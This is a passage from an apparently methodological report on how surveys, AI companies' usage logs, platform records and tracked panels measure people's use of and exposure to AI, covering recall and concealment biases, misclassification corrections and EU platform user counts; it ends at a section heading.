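The survey would show younger people as twice as exposed as older people even when the two groups were equally exposed. It could even rank the groups in the wrong order. If only 600 younger adults had been exposed, 480 would say so, and they would still appear more exposed than the older group, whose true exposure was 50% higher.

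Surveys may already be showing a false gap in AI exposure between age groups. In Gallup's later survey, reported use of personalised content was fairly even across groups, while 43 percent of adults under 30 used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 19 percent of seniors. A single question about "AI" will tend to capture the age gap in generative AI use and miss the more even use of personalised content. Researchers can correct for imperfect recognition, but they need a separate recognition rate for each group, because an average rate would leave the false gap in place.

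### Whether labels and lessons raise awareness alone

People learn from a label that AI was involved in a contact that has already happened, so labels should raise awareness without changing exposure. The experiment with 21 women roughly tests this idea because its warning worked much as a label would, and accuracy was 33 points higher with the warning. But labels can help only where someone applies them, and Joan cannot learn from them about posts she never saw.

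General lessons about AI are less certain to help. *The Ranking Effect* notes that early attempts to explain Facebook's feed to its users had limited benefits, partly because they were too generic. Lessons that make people more suspicious may also cause more false alarms, as happened at the start of the image test.

Over time, becoming aware of AI can change how much people are exposed to it. Eslami and colleagues wrote to their participants two to six months after showing them what Facebook had hidden. Of the 30 who replied, 83 percent said they had changed how they used the site. Thirteen had started using the feed settings for the first time, and most of those chose to sort posts by time, which reduced their exposure to the ranking program. Three used Facebook less, including one who had stopped altogether.

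People who had just spent up to three hours studying their own feed are not typical, and those who had changed something may have been more likely to reply. Maese expects the opposite from the public as a whole. She told Axios that she doesn't see anyone giving up social media or streaming, whether or not they know about the AI. Whether people change their habits may depend on how easy it is to switch the AI off.

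A government that runs an AI literacy campaign should not assume that exposure stayed the same. Suppose that before the campaign 90 percent of adults were exposed to AI and 40 percent of those noticed, so 36 percent of adults reported contact with it. After the campaign, 60 percent of those exposed notice, but exposure has fallen to 80 percent because some people have turned off ranked feeds and AI features. Reported contact rises to 48 percent, and the government wrongly concludes that exposure has gone up by a third.

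## What surveys of AI use measure

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, any of which can lead to a wrong answer. Someone asked whether they use AI has to understand what "using AI" means, recall what they have done, judge whether any of it counts, and decide whether to tell a stranger.

Surveys of AI use measure what people report, which may differ from what they use. A respondent may take AI to mean only chatbots and leave out other uses. Another may understand the question but forget the two evenings last spring when he planned a holiday with ChatGPT. If he remembers them, he still has to judge whether two evenings make him a user. A student who used a chatbot an hour ago may say no because her university forbids it.

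Errors also arise because most people pollsters approach don't take part. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues put the cumulative response rate at 3 percent. About 12 percent of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 74 percent of those invited to join its panel agreed, 40 percent of those who joined were still active, and 87 percent of the active members it sampled completed the questionnaire. Pew weights the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and how often people go online. Weighting won't correct the error if people who join panels are keener on chatbots than people with the same characteristics who don't join.

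### How the wording changes the number

In August 2024, Pew asked Americans whether they had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 33 percent of adults said they had. In February 2026 it changed the wording to "Do you ever use", and 49 percent said yes. The new wording probably excludes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change alone should have lowered the figure.

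Pew also changed who got the question. In 2024 it skipped the 28 percent of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots and counted them as non-users, although some may have typed questions into Copilot without knowing the word "chatbot". In 2026 it asked everyone. By then only 13 percent had heard nothing about chatbots, so even if all of them had said yes, 36 percent of adults would still have counted as users under the old filter, more than in 2024. Chatbot use therefore grew, but not necessarily by exactly the 16 points between the two surveys. Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone rose from 23 percent in early 2024 to 34 percent a year later under the old wording, and then to 44 percent under the new one, so the new wording does not seem to have caused a jump.

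The 49 percent also includes occasional and daily users. Only 34 percent of adults use a chatbot at least several times a week, and 24 percent use one daily. A newspaper could truthfully report that half of Americans use chatbots or that a third do, depending on how often someone must use one to be counted.

Pew's question about how often people interact with AI doesn't offer "never" as an answer. The lowest answer, which 34 percent chose, is "less often" than several times a week. Joan would have had to choose it too, alongside people who notice AI once a week, so the answers cannot show how many people think they have no contact with AI. In Pew's published list for 2026, this question follows a new one about the first type of AI that comes to mind, so people who had just typed "ChatGPT" may have counted only chatbots.

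The Census Bureau's household figure of 57 percent, from June 2025, shows what happens when the unit changes. The question covered the past two months. Suppose every household had two adults, each with the same chance *p* of using AI, whatever the other did. The share of households with at least one user would be:

1 − (1 − p)²

The household figure reaches 57 percent when *p* is only 34 percent. If partners always did the same thing, *p* would be 57 percent. We cannot tell these two cases apart from the household figure alone, and real households are more complicated because they can include lodgers and teenagers.

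USAFacts reports that household use was highest among adults aged 40 to 54, at 65.2 percent, compared with 62.6 percent among those aged 25 to 39. Teenagers may also explain this odd pattern, since many parents in their forties may have been reporting their children's use of AI for homework. Parents may also have missed some of that use, because answering for a household requires knowing what everyone else in it does on their phones.

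### What people remember

People are poor at recalling how much they use digital media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged media use. The two correlated only moderately, and the self-reports were rarely accurate. Measures of problematic use matched the logs even less well, so questionnaires may be a poor way to measure dependence on AI.

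A correlation between reported and true use shows whether people who report using AI more actually do, but not whether the amounts they report are right. If everyone reported half of their true use, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated national total would be half the true figure.

Those comparisons predate chatbots, but two recent studies suggest that people remember some things about their chatbot use better than others. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 exported ChatGPT histories. The amounts of use roughly agreed. Minutes per session overlapped, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained. But paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the histories, and the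 survey answers covered a median of two kinds of task, compared with four in the histories. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own history, so some of the gap could come from differences between the groups. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 28 points between groups this small. People probably remember the long prompts they worked on and forget the one-line questions.

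*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people's accounts of their AI use with their chat histories. The researchers collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people and used a language model to sort the personal ones by which of eight roles they gave the chatbot, such as making a decision for the user or helping the user weigh one up. Before seeing the results, participants said which roles they used most, and only 12 of the 52 named their most frequent one correctly. Random guessing would have produced about six or seven correct answers.

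People mostly erred in ways that made them look better. In the histories, the chatbot's most common role was to decide, but that role ranked third in people's reports. Helping them deliberate ranked second in the reports and second to last in the histories.

Some of the disagreement may come from the language model that did the sorting. For one role, in which the chatbot interprets someone's feelings or intentions, two human annotators agreed with only 30 and 47 percent of its labels. When surveyed, 92 percent of participants agreed that the report on their use was accurate. But survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a known limitation that *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists as acquiescence bias.

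People also misjudge how much they would use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would do simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, alone or with AI, and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group expected to use AI for 33 percent of the tasks, and the second used it for 47 percent. On the easier versions, the figures were 20 and 38 percent. Having a chatbot available may have encouraged people to use it, and the study tested predictions rather than memories of past use. Still, people who cannot remember how often they used AI last month may estimate it from the same beliefs about their habits.

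### What people admit

University of Chicago researchers Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 undergraduates there about their own use of AI and other students' use. About 60 percent said they used it, and about 90 percent thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. Asking about others is called indirect questioning, and it relies on people having no reason to be ashamed of what others do. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the true figure is much closer to 90 percent, and mentions seeing ChatGPT open on laptops all over the classroom.

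The researchers showed the result to other students to find out why the gap exists. Most attributed it to shame or a fear of seeming unable to do the work. This is some evidence of concealment, but these students were giving opinions about other people's motives.

Another explanation is that students overestimate their peers' AI use because it is so visible on campus. The Hechinger Report compares this to surveys about drinking, in which students often overestimate how heavily others drink.

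The wording of the question also matters. If 60 percent of students use AI, then the average student uses it, and so does what Imas calls a "representative friend". Every respondent could therefore truthfully say yes, even if they all knew the exact share. The University of Chicago's account of the study treats the two figures as estimates of the same quantity, which would be right only if students had estimated what share of their peers use AI.

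Some students surely hide their use, but the 30-point gap does not measure how many. A correction from one campus would not work elsewhere. Imas expects the bias to reverse in workplaces where managers encourage AI, because people there may overstate their use.

### Letting people admit things privately

A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without revealing who they are. Researchers split a sample at random and show one half a list of harmless statements. The other half sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have used AI to cheat". Everyone says how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the first half averages 1.80 and the second 2.05, then about 25 percent of people have used AI to cheat.

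The method works only if the extra statement does not change how people answer the others and nobody lies about the count. People may lie if every statement is true of them, because reporting the maximum would reveal their answer to the extra statement. Researchers therefore try to include some statements that few people would agree with.

List experiments have found many people hiding their AI use in some places and few in others. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) studied 1,386 undergraduates in May 2023 at a Vietnamese university that could expel students for repeated cheating. The list experiment suggested that almost three times as many students had cheated with ChatGPT as admitted it when asked directly.

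Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked paid participants in online studies whether they had ever used AI to help complete one. When asked directly, 11.3 percent said yes. A list experiment, which asks indirectly, gave 14.2 percent, not a statistically significant difference. But when the researchers examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users from the same study platform, they found that 68.4 percent had used it to help complete a study.

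The 408 are a different group who use ChatGPT more heavily, so the figures are not directly comparable. But about 63 percent of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If these workers had used AI on a study at the same rate as the 408, then at least 43 percent of all the workers (0.63 × 0.684) had done so, even if none of the others had. This is three times what the list experiment found, so most of the people it missed were probably not hiding their AI use.

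Forgetting is a more likely explanation. The 408 workers had made 712,930 submissions, about 1,750 each. Only 1 percent involved help from ChatGPT, and a few workers accounted for most of those. Someone who asked ChatGPT about one question two years and a thousand studies ago can sincerely say no. The 68.4 percent may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used a language model to read the histories and one wrong label is enough to count a worker as a user. It could also be too low, because most of the workers used other chatbots whose histories the researchers did not collect.

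List experiments need large samples. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 people directly and got a 95 percent confidence interval 5.6 points wide. Their list experiment used 1,996 people, and its interval was 9 points wide even with an efficient design in which everyone saw two lists, one of which contained the sensitive statement. The added privacy also would not have changed Joan's answer, because she had nothing to hide.

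### How wrong answers change a percentage

For a yes-or-no question, the combined effect of all these errors depends on two numbers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of exposed people who say yes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of unexposed people who say no. If the true share exposed is *p*, then:

reported share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first part is the people who rightly say yes, and the second is the people who wrongly do. Suppose that 90 percent of adults met AI last week, that 40 percent of those noticed, and that 5 percent of the rest mistook something else for AI:

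0.40 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.365

The survey reports 36.5 percent. Over the next year, people get better at spotting AI and sensitivity rises to 60 percent, while exposure stays the same:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.545

The survey now reports 54.5 percent, although nobody has met any more AI than before.

Rearranging the formula gives the true share from the reported one, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

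p = (reported share + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With the right values, the first survey gives (0.365 − 0.05) ÷ 0.35 = 0.90, which is correct. But someone has to supply those values. An analyst who assumes a sensitivity of 50 percent when it is really 40 gets 0.315 ÷ 0.45 = 0.70, so a ten-point error in the assumption makes the answer wrong by twenty points.

An analyst who doesn't know the survey's sensitivity, the share of exposed people who say yes, can conclude very little from the reported figure. It is consistent with any true share from about 33 percent, if every exposed person said yes, to 100 percent, if only 36.5 percent of them did.

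The correction also magnifies sampling error. Dividing by 0.35 turns Pew's margin of 1.6 points into about 4.6 points, not counting any uncertainty about the sensitivity.

False alarms barely matter in this example because so few people are unexposed. They matter a great deal when exposure is rare. Suppose that software decided a benefits claim for 2 percent of adults last year, and that sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the first survey. The reported share would be:

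0.40 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.057

That is nearly three times the truth, and about six in seven of the people who said yes would be wrong.

Specificity is probably quite high for deliberate use. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in 2024 and found 1,166 who said they used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 1,043 who completed the main survey, 43 said there that they did not use one. If their second answers were right, about 2 percent of non-users had wrongly said yes the first time, a specificity of about 98 percent. The researchers did not ask the people who had said no again, so the study gives no estimate of sensitivity.

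### Asking better questions

The simplest improvement is to ask about specific products instead of "AI" in general. In a survey on smart devices, Pew first asked people whether they had a thermostat, a doorbell or a vacuum. It then described what AI does in each one, named some brands, and asked whether theirs used AI. Among people with a doorbell, 27 percent said it used AI and 4 percent were not sure. Respondents no longer had to decide what AI means, but they still had to know whether their own device used it.

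Researchers can go further and ask only about things people can see. Joan could say whether she searched the web last week, scrolled through a feed or applied for a job. The researchers would then have to find out which of those services used AI. Gallup took this approach with its six products, and the weather apps are an example of how it can go wrong. Still, it leaves the question of whether a service uses AI to researchers, who can often check, rather than to respondents, who cannot.

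A checklist also helps respondents judge what counts as use. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, had participants tick the ways they used AI from a list that included coding, schoolwork and "tried but irregular use". The man who planned a holiday with ChatGPT could tick the last of these without deciding whether he was a user. Asking about a fixed period, such as the past seven days, would also help him, because he would not have to think back to last spring.

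Pollsters disagree about whether to offer "not sure". The same experiment left the neutral option out of a question about remote work, citing earlier research which found that such options let people avoid thinking. That is reasonable for opinions, since most people do lean one way, but not for questions of fact, because a person who doesn't know whether their thermostat uses AI can only guess. The size of the unsure group is also useful. It was 2 to 4 percent for the home devices and 10 percent for AI search summaries, which suggests that people find it harder to recognize AI on a screen than in a home device.

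When pollsters have to reword a question, they can give the old wording to a random half of the sample for one round. The difference between the halves is the effect of the wording, and the trend can continue from there. Such a comparison would make the 16-point rise in chatbot use much easier to interpret.

### Which policy questions surveys can answer

Surveys are a good way to find out whether people deliberately use AI. They are particularly valuable for learning about non-users, who don't appear in a chatbot company's logs. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users gave a lack of interest as a major reason for not using AI, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. A ministry planning free courses could learn from this that lessons would remove the main obstacle for only a minority, and could use a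 survey to find out who they are.

Surveys are also the only direct source on what people think and want, although attitude questions have wording problems of their own. In the Census survey, 21.6 percent felt they controlled when they were using AI. Of the 52 people who gave Cheng and colleagues their histories, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. The histories show how much they used it, but not whether that was more than they wanted.

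Surveys give a rough figure for how much people deliberately use AI, but they are less reliable about what people use it for. If a government surveys people about whether they ask chatbots for medical advice, some respondents are likely to forget that they have and others to keep quiet about it. Small differences between groups may reflect how willing people are to admit asking, rather than how many ask.

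Surveys cannot measure how many people encounter AI without noticing, how much each of them encounters, or whether either number is rising. They also cannot count the decisions that software makes about people, as the benefits example showed. Joan can report that she applied for four jobs this year, but a government would have to ask the employers how many of her applications a program scored.

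## What company usage records measure

Companies that run AI services record each message as it arrives, so their data doesn't depend on anyone's memory. If a student uses ChatGPT but denies it in a survey, OpenAI's logs still include the student's messages.

Until recently, outsiders saw almost no company usage records. The US digital-rights group CDT (2024) warned that policymakers faced a "use case information gap". Many AI companies let researchers test their products for harmful uses, but none told them how people used those products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have since published studies of their own logs. For some questions, millions of recorded conversations are firmer evidence than a few thousand interviews. But a company makes several choices between logging a message and publishing a percentage, and each one affects what the percentage measures.

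### From a message to a percentage

The man who planned a holiday with ChatGPT on two evenings last spring left a few events in OpenAI's logs, one for each question he sent. OpenAI publishes breakdowns by month, country, subscription plan and declared age, so it must be able to link each message to at least those details.

An account is "active" in a given week if it produced at least one event. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly active users in September 2025, when OpenAI released *How people are using ChatGPT*, then the largest study of its logs. David Deming, an economist who helped write that study, has since put the number at roughly 900 million. The holiday planner was active in only one or two weeks of the year, so most weekly counts leave him out, although he could truthfully tell a pollster that he has used ChatGPT. Weekly counts also include some people more than once, because, as OpenAI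 has acknowledged, some have several accounts and some use several devices without logging in.

OpenAI samples messages to find out what people do with ChatGPT. For the 2025 study, it drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Signals, the data series that continues the study, began with 100,000 messages a month and now uses a million.

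Other companies sample different units. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classifies whole conversations. If one person asks a single question about a rash and another sends 19 messages to get an essay rewritten, health makes up 5 percent of their messages but 50 percent of their conversations. A health share from OpenAI is therefore not comparable with one from Anthropic. The companies also use different categories. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three companies match conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of work activities. Anthropic reports individual tasks, while OpenAI and Microsoft use broader groups of activities.

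Next, a language model labels each sampled message. OpenAI published the instructions it gives the model in the documentation for the first version of Signals. To classify a message as work-related or not, the model reads it along with the earlier messages in the conversation and outputs 1 or 0. The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work-related message and a question about ice and pimples as an example of one that isn't. If Joan asked a chatbot to polish her job application, the label would be a guess about whether the message was work-related.

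The model's mistakes distort a percentage in the same way as survey respondents' mistakes. If 25 percent of messages are really about work, and the model catches 90 percent of those but wrongly includes 10 percent of the rest, the published share will be:

0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.30

In a sample of a million messages, the margin of sampling error on a share of around 30 percent is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so almost all of the error that matters comes from other sources.

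OpenAI adds random noise to its counts before releasing them. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to learn about a particular message from the published figures. The amount of noise depends on how much one message could change the counts. In the first version, a message could appear in at most 21 of the breakdowns and had a weight of at most 1.5 (the weights correct for days when the system sampled too many or too few messages). One message could therefore have a combined influence of at most 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. Noise on that scale is negligible in a count of 30,000 messages, but could visibly shift a count of 50 from a small US state.

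### What the current figures show, and about whom

OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through its 24 files and compared July 2024 with September 2026:

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
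| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything work-related | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The last row shows work making up a smaller share of ChatGPT messages, but the total has grown, so the number of work messages may still have risen. It fell only if total messages grew by less than 60 percent (51.6 ÷ 32.2 ≈ 1.6). Weekly users have more than doubled from about 400 million in early 2025.

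Some of the work has also moved to products that Signals does not cover, such as Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating programming and other long tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use inside OpenAI. If a programmer switched from ChatGPT to Codex, Signals would record less technical help, even if she now used AI all day.

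OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. The sample behind it leaves out:

- people who use ChatGPT without logging in
- anyone who has not declared an age of at least 18
- business accounts
- people who have deleted their accounts
- people who have refused to let OpenAI train its models on their data.

OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business use. The effect of excluding people who opt out of training is harder to assess. They may be more cautious about privacy or discuss more sensitive matters, but the published figures include none of their messages, so we cannot tell from the figures how these people differ from other users.

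Anthropic's counterpart to Signals, the Economic Index, relied on a seven-day sample for each of its earlier editions. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled some conversations every day. The personal share of conversations rises from around 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample always includes a weekend but can miss events such as a tax deadline, so some of the changes between earlier editions may only reflect which week Anthropic picked.

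The same edition also shows why message counts are a poor measure of how much AI people are exposed to. When people write a blog post in Claude's chat window, the median conversation has 13 rounds. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the median session that produces a blog post has one human message. Both kinds of session produce an AI-written post, but counting messages makes the chat user appear to have had thirteen times as much contact with AI.

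### Accounts are not people

In company usage records, a couple who share a subscription appear as one account, and a 15-year-old who claims to be 18 appears as an adult. Companies can correct for some of this, but they start with accounts rather than the residents a government wants to know about.

Company logs leave out non-users, so percentages drawn from them are easy to misread. According to Rijo, people aged 65 and over sent 2.7 percent of consumer ChatGPT messages in September 2026, three times their share in July 2024. This is a share of messages, not the share of older people who use ChatGPT. It could come from many older people who send a few messages each or from a few who send hundreds, and the rise could reflect new users or heavier use by existing ones. To work out what share of older people use ChatGPT, a ministry would need to know how many of them sent at least one message.

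Signals does not report how many people in a country use ChatGPT. In the first version, every published value was either a share of messages or a rank, and the current map still ranks countries by messages per person. The companies' figures also reveal little about how use is spread across people. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the text ChatGPT processes comes from a small fraction of heavy users. Epoch AI thinks individuals probably use chatbots much more intensely than they used to, but calls the evidence limited.

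Logs also reveal little about who the users are, because they record tasks rather than jobs. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users and linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions, so an estimate of the number of managers from the logs alone would have been far too low. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other things.

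### The assistant inside another firm's product

The delivery company that answered Joan probably rented its language model, as companies usually do, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one firm's software send text to another's and receive a reply. Joan sent her complaint to the delivery company, whose software forwarded it to the model and sent her the result.

When a delivery company uses an AI model to answer its customers, the model provider's log records the requests as coming from the company. If 10,000 people write about parcels in a month, the provider may be unable to tell whether the requests concern 10,000 people or 500 people who wrote repeatedly. The delivery company knows who its customers are, but it has no obvious reason to publish how many of them received a reply from a machine. Establishing that a particular customer was exposed therefore requires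 records from both firms.

Usage reports include some of this traffic. The Economic Index covers API requests that go directly through Anthropic, but not those that reach Claude through another company's service. It can show what kinds of output these requests produce, but not how many people read it. A classifier would probably label the reply to Joan as work, since answering complaints is someone's job, even though she was trying to track down a parcel on her own time.

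Company usage records miss some exposure to AI even when one company owns both the model and the product. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. They used only conversations in Copilot's chat, which leaves out uses such as clicking a button to have Outlook summarise an email thread. They also excluded schools and universities, and data that Microsoft must keep separate under its EU Data Boundary. They estimate that 82 to 89 percent of the chat is for work. A government could learn a lot from this study about office workers who talk to Copilot, but very little about people who receive the emails it writes.

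Google is in a better position to count because it runs both the search page and the model that writes the summaries on it. It reports 2.5 billion monthly users of these summaries. But according to Nordqvist, Google's study of what people do with its AI covered the Gemini app, the API and AI Mode, a version of search that people choose to open. These products fit personal exposure much better than summaries that people didn't ask for.

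### What the companies do not publish

Companies choose what to analyze in their logs and which results to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic or pornographic content. A use can be missing from a report even if the company deletes no data. OpenAI's list of topics includes fiction, games and role play, and relationships, but has no category for sexual content, so the model that classifies messages has to put such messages in another category.

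The AI Observatory, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions launched in August 2026, tries to provide a check on companies' usage reports. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, says "there is no independent source to corroborate" them. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that the team combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. The datasets hold 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025.

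The Observatory's team also tested how the filter in Anthropic's own reports would affect their data. It would drop about 48 percent of the conversations, and these differed in kind from the ones it would keep, which can skew the published percentages. For example, if a sensitive topic made up 5 percent of the kept conversations and 20 percent of the dropped ones, the published share would be 5 percent, but the true share would be about 12 percent (0.52 × 5 + 0.48 × 20).

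The 48 percent describes only the Observatory's collection, and Anthropic's logs could contain a very different mix. People who donate conversations to researchers are unusual too. WildChat, a large public dataset, contains conversations that users of free chatbots on a website for software developers agreed to release. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat with the scheme OpenAI uses and found that most were work-related, compared with about a third of messages in the latest Signals data. The gap probably comes from who visits such a website and from a definition of work that included academic tasks.

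### Outside researchers and Anthropic's data

Another approach is to let outsiders query the company's own logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with labs at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what task the person was working on, and Claude answered them for each conversation in the sample. Anthropic's software then grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude wrote a description of each cluster. The researchers saw only the descriptions and the counts, not the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues designed this system, originally called Clio, so that the company could study usage without its staff reading people's chats.

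Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company controlled most of the process. The data and computing stayed on its servers. It chose partners it already knew, helped them phrase their questions, and put the final versions through legal and privacy review. Its staff read every cluster before sharing the results and had the final say on what to share. They redacted or removed clusters covering 4.3 percent of conversations for Stanford, 3.9 percent for Oxford and 3.0 percent for METR. The Oxford figure excludes one question that Anthropic withheld entirely because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. The pilot left out business and API customers, so it could not have covered the delivery company's replies.

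Anthropic's partners could publish findings that the company might dislike. The agreements limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the accuracy of the research and the company's confidential information. Confidential information could cover a lot, but Anthropic says the only results it held back for safety reasons were those that described how people got around its safeguards.

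*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford paper, states that Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, under 5 percent of the total. Anthropic says, however, that most of the clusters describing violations stayed in the dataset. Someone who read only the paper might conclude that the remaining 249,834 conversations contain no misuse.

Outsiders also cannot check whether Claude answered their questions correctly. Anthropic's staff normally refine the wording of a question over several weeks. The partners had to practise on WildChat, where the conversations are more casual, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's real traffic. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The Stanford team reported that over half of conversations involved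 consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, but this result depends on what Claude considers consequential.

Effort seems to be a bigger obstacle than privacy to more access of this kind. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the released clusters, and they could not identify anyone.

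### What feed operators record

The companies that run feeds hold the logs that could best measure ambient exposure. The basic unit of these logs is the impression, the display of one item on one screen. A typical entry records the account, the item, its position in the feed, the time and how long the item stayed in view, plus the watch time if it is a video. Companies need these records to train their ranking programs to predict what keeps people watching.

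Joan probably generated several hundred such entries over breakfast, although she noticed no AI. From them an operator could work out both reach and dose for its accounts. It could also show whether the contacts were spread evenly or concentrated among a few heavy users, which mattered so much in Birley. Some operators could separate people who use the ranked feed from those who have switched to a chronological one, which neither a survey nor a chatbot log can do. Because the operator runs both the program and the screen, no second firm holds the other half of the record.

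These logs count accounts, so combining totals from several platforms would require knowing which accounts belong to the same person. They also record what Joan saw but not what she would have seen without the program.

Operators rarely release usage records, because what someone watches can reveal their health, religion or sexuality, and because the records are valuable to competitors. The public mostly gets totals, such as a video's view count, which don't show how the views are spread across viewers. Companies may also withhold data during a dispute, as Google did when it contested Pew's findings on AI summaries without publishing its own click logs.

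Privacy justifies withholding individual histories, but it is a weak reason to withhold summaries. An operator could publish how many adult accounts in a country saw 1 to 100 ranked items last month, how many saw 101 to 1,000, and so on, with noise added as OpenAI does. This would give a government most of the exposure data it lacks without revealing anyone's viewing.

### A law that depends on company counts

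The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms count the people exposed to their content, because its strictest rules start at 45 million monthly active recipients. Under Article 3, a platform's active recipients include people who see what it displays and people who ask it to host something. For a search engine, they are people who submit a query and are exposed to the results. People count even if they have no account. Under the preamble, companies should count someone who uses both the website and the app only once where possible, and they may leave out bots, but they do not have to track individuals for the count.

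When a company cannot tell who was exposed, the estimate can depend on the counting method. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside items from other sellers, and only the other sellers' items bring it under the rules for platforms. In 2023 the European Commission counted more than 83 million monthly recipients and put Zalando in the strictest tier. Zalando had originally estimated about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of the value of sales. The Commission's figure was far above the threshold for that tier and Zalando's was well below it, so the counting method determined whether the strictest rules applied.

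In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for the Commission, allowing it to treat all 83 million of Zalando's visitors as exposed to other sellers' items. Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen those items from those who had not. It said it would appeal.

The Court's approach can overcount, because some visitors surely saw only Zalando's own clothes. But Zalando's method undercounted by much more, because people can see an item without buying it. Zalando's two figures imply that other sellers had about 36 percent of sales. If they also had 36 percent of the items on display, placed at random, then someone who looked at ten items would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.64¹⁰) of seeing at least one item from another seller.

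The ruling also puts the burden of missing records on the company that failed to keep them. If a regulator applied the same rule to AI, a search company that could not show who had seen an AI summary would have to count everyone who searched as having seen one, which would give it a reason to keep better logs.

ChatGPT joined the strictest tier in August 2026, and its extra duties start in December, four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The 159 million monthly users OpenAI disclosed exclude people who chat without using search, and may count some people twice. The figure is still a rough measure of reach, equal to about 35 percent of the EU's 450 million residents. Signals, by contrast, gives governments only a ranking of countries.

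## Tracked panels and donated data

Company logs cover everyone who uses a service, but outsiders rarely see them. Researchers can instead get records from users themselves. In a *tracked panel*, people let software record what they do online from then on. In *data donation*, people request their records from a company and give them to researchers, who can then see what they did before the study began. The comparisons of reported and logged ChatGPT use relied on donated histories. Both methods start by recruiting people, so one study can cover several services and include people who never use a chatbot.

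### How a tracked panel works

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The polling company Ipsos had recruited them by drawing postal addresses at random, inviting residents to join a survey panel, and asking panel members to install a tracking app. Pew started with 1,254 tracked members who had answered one of its surveys in 2023. By March 2025, 1,102 were still in the tracked panel, 992 of those let Ipsos share their individual browsing data with clients, and 900 were active that month.

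The app recorded the address of each page and the time and length of the visit, but not what the page contained. So in April, Pew had a program fetch the pages and search their text for a long list of AI-related terms. Pew also trained a classifier on 509 hand-labelled pages to separate pages that focus on AI from those that mention it in passing. The data covered about 2.5 million visits to 1.1 million addresses.

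### What Pew found

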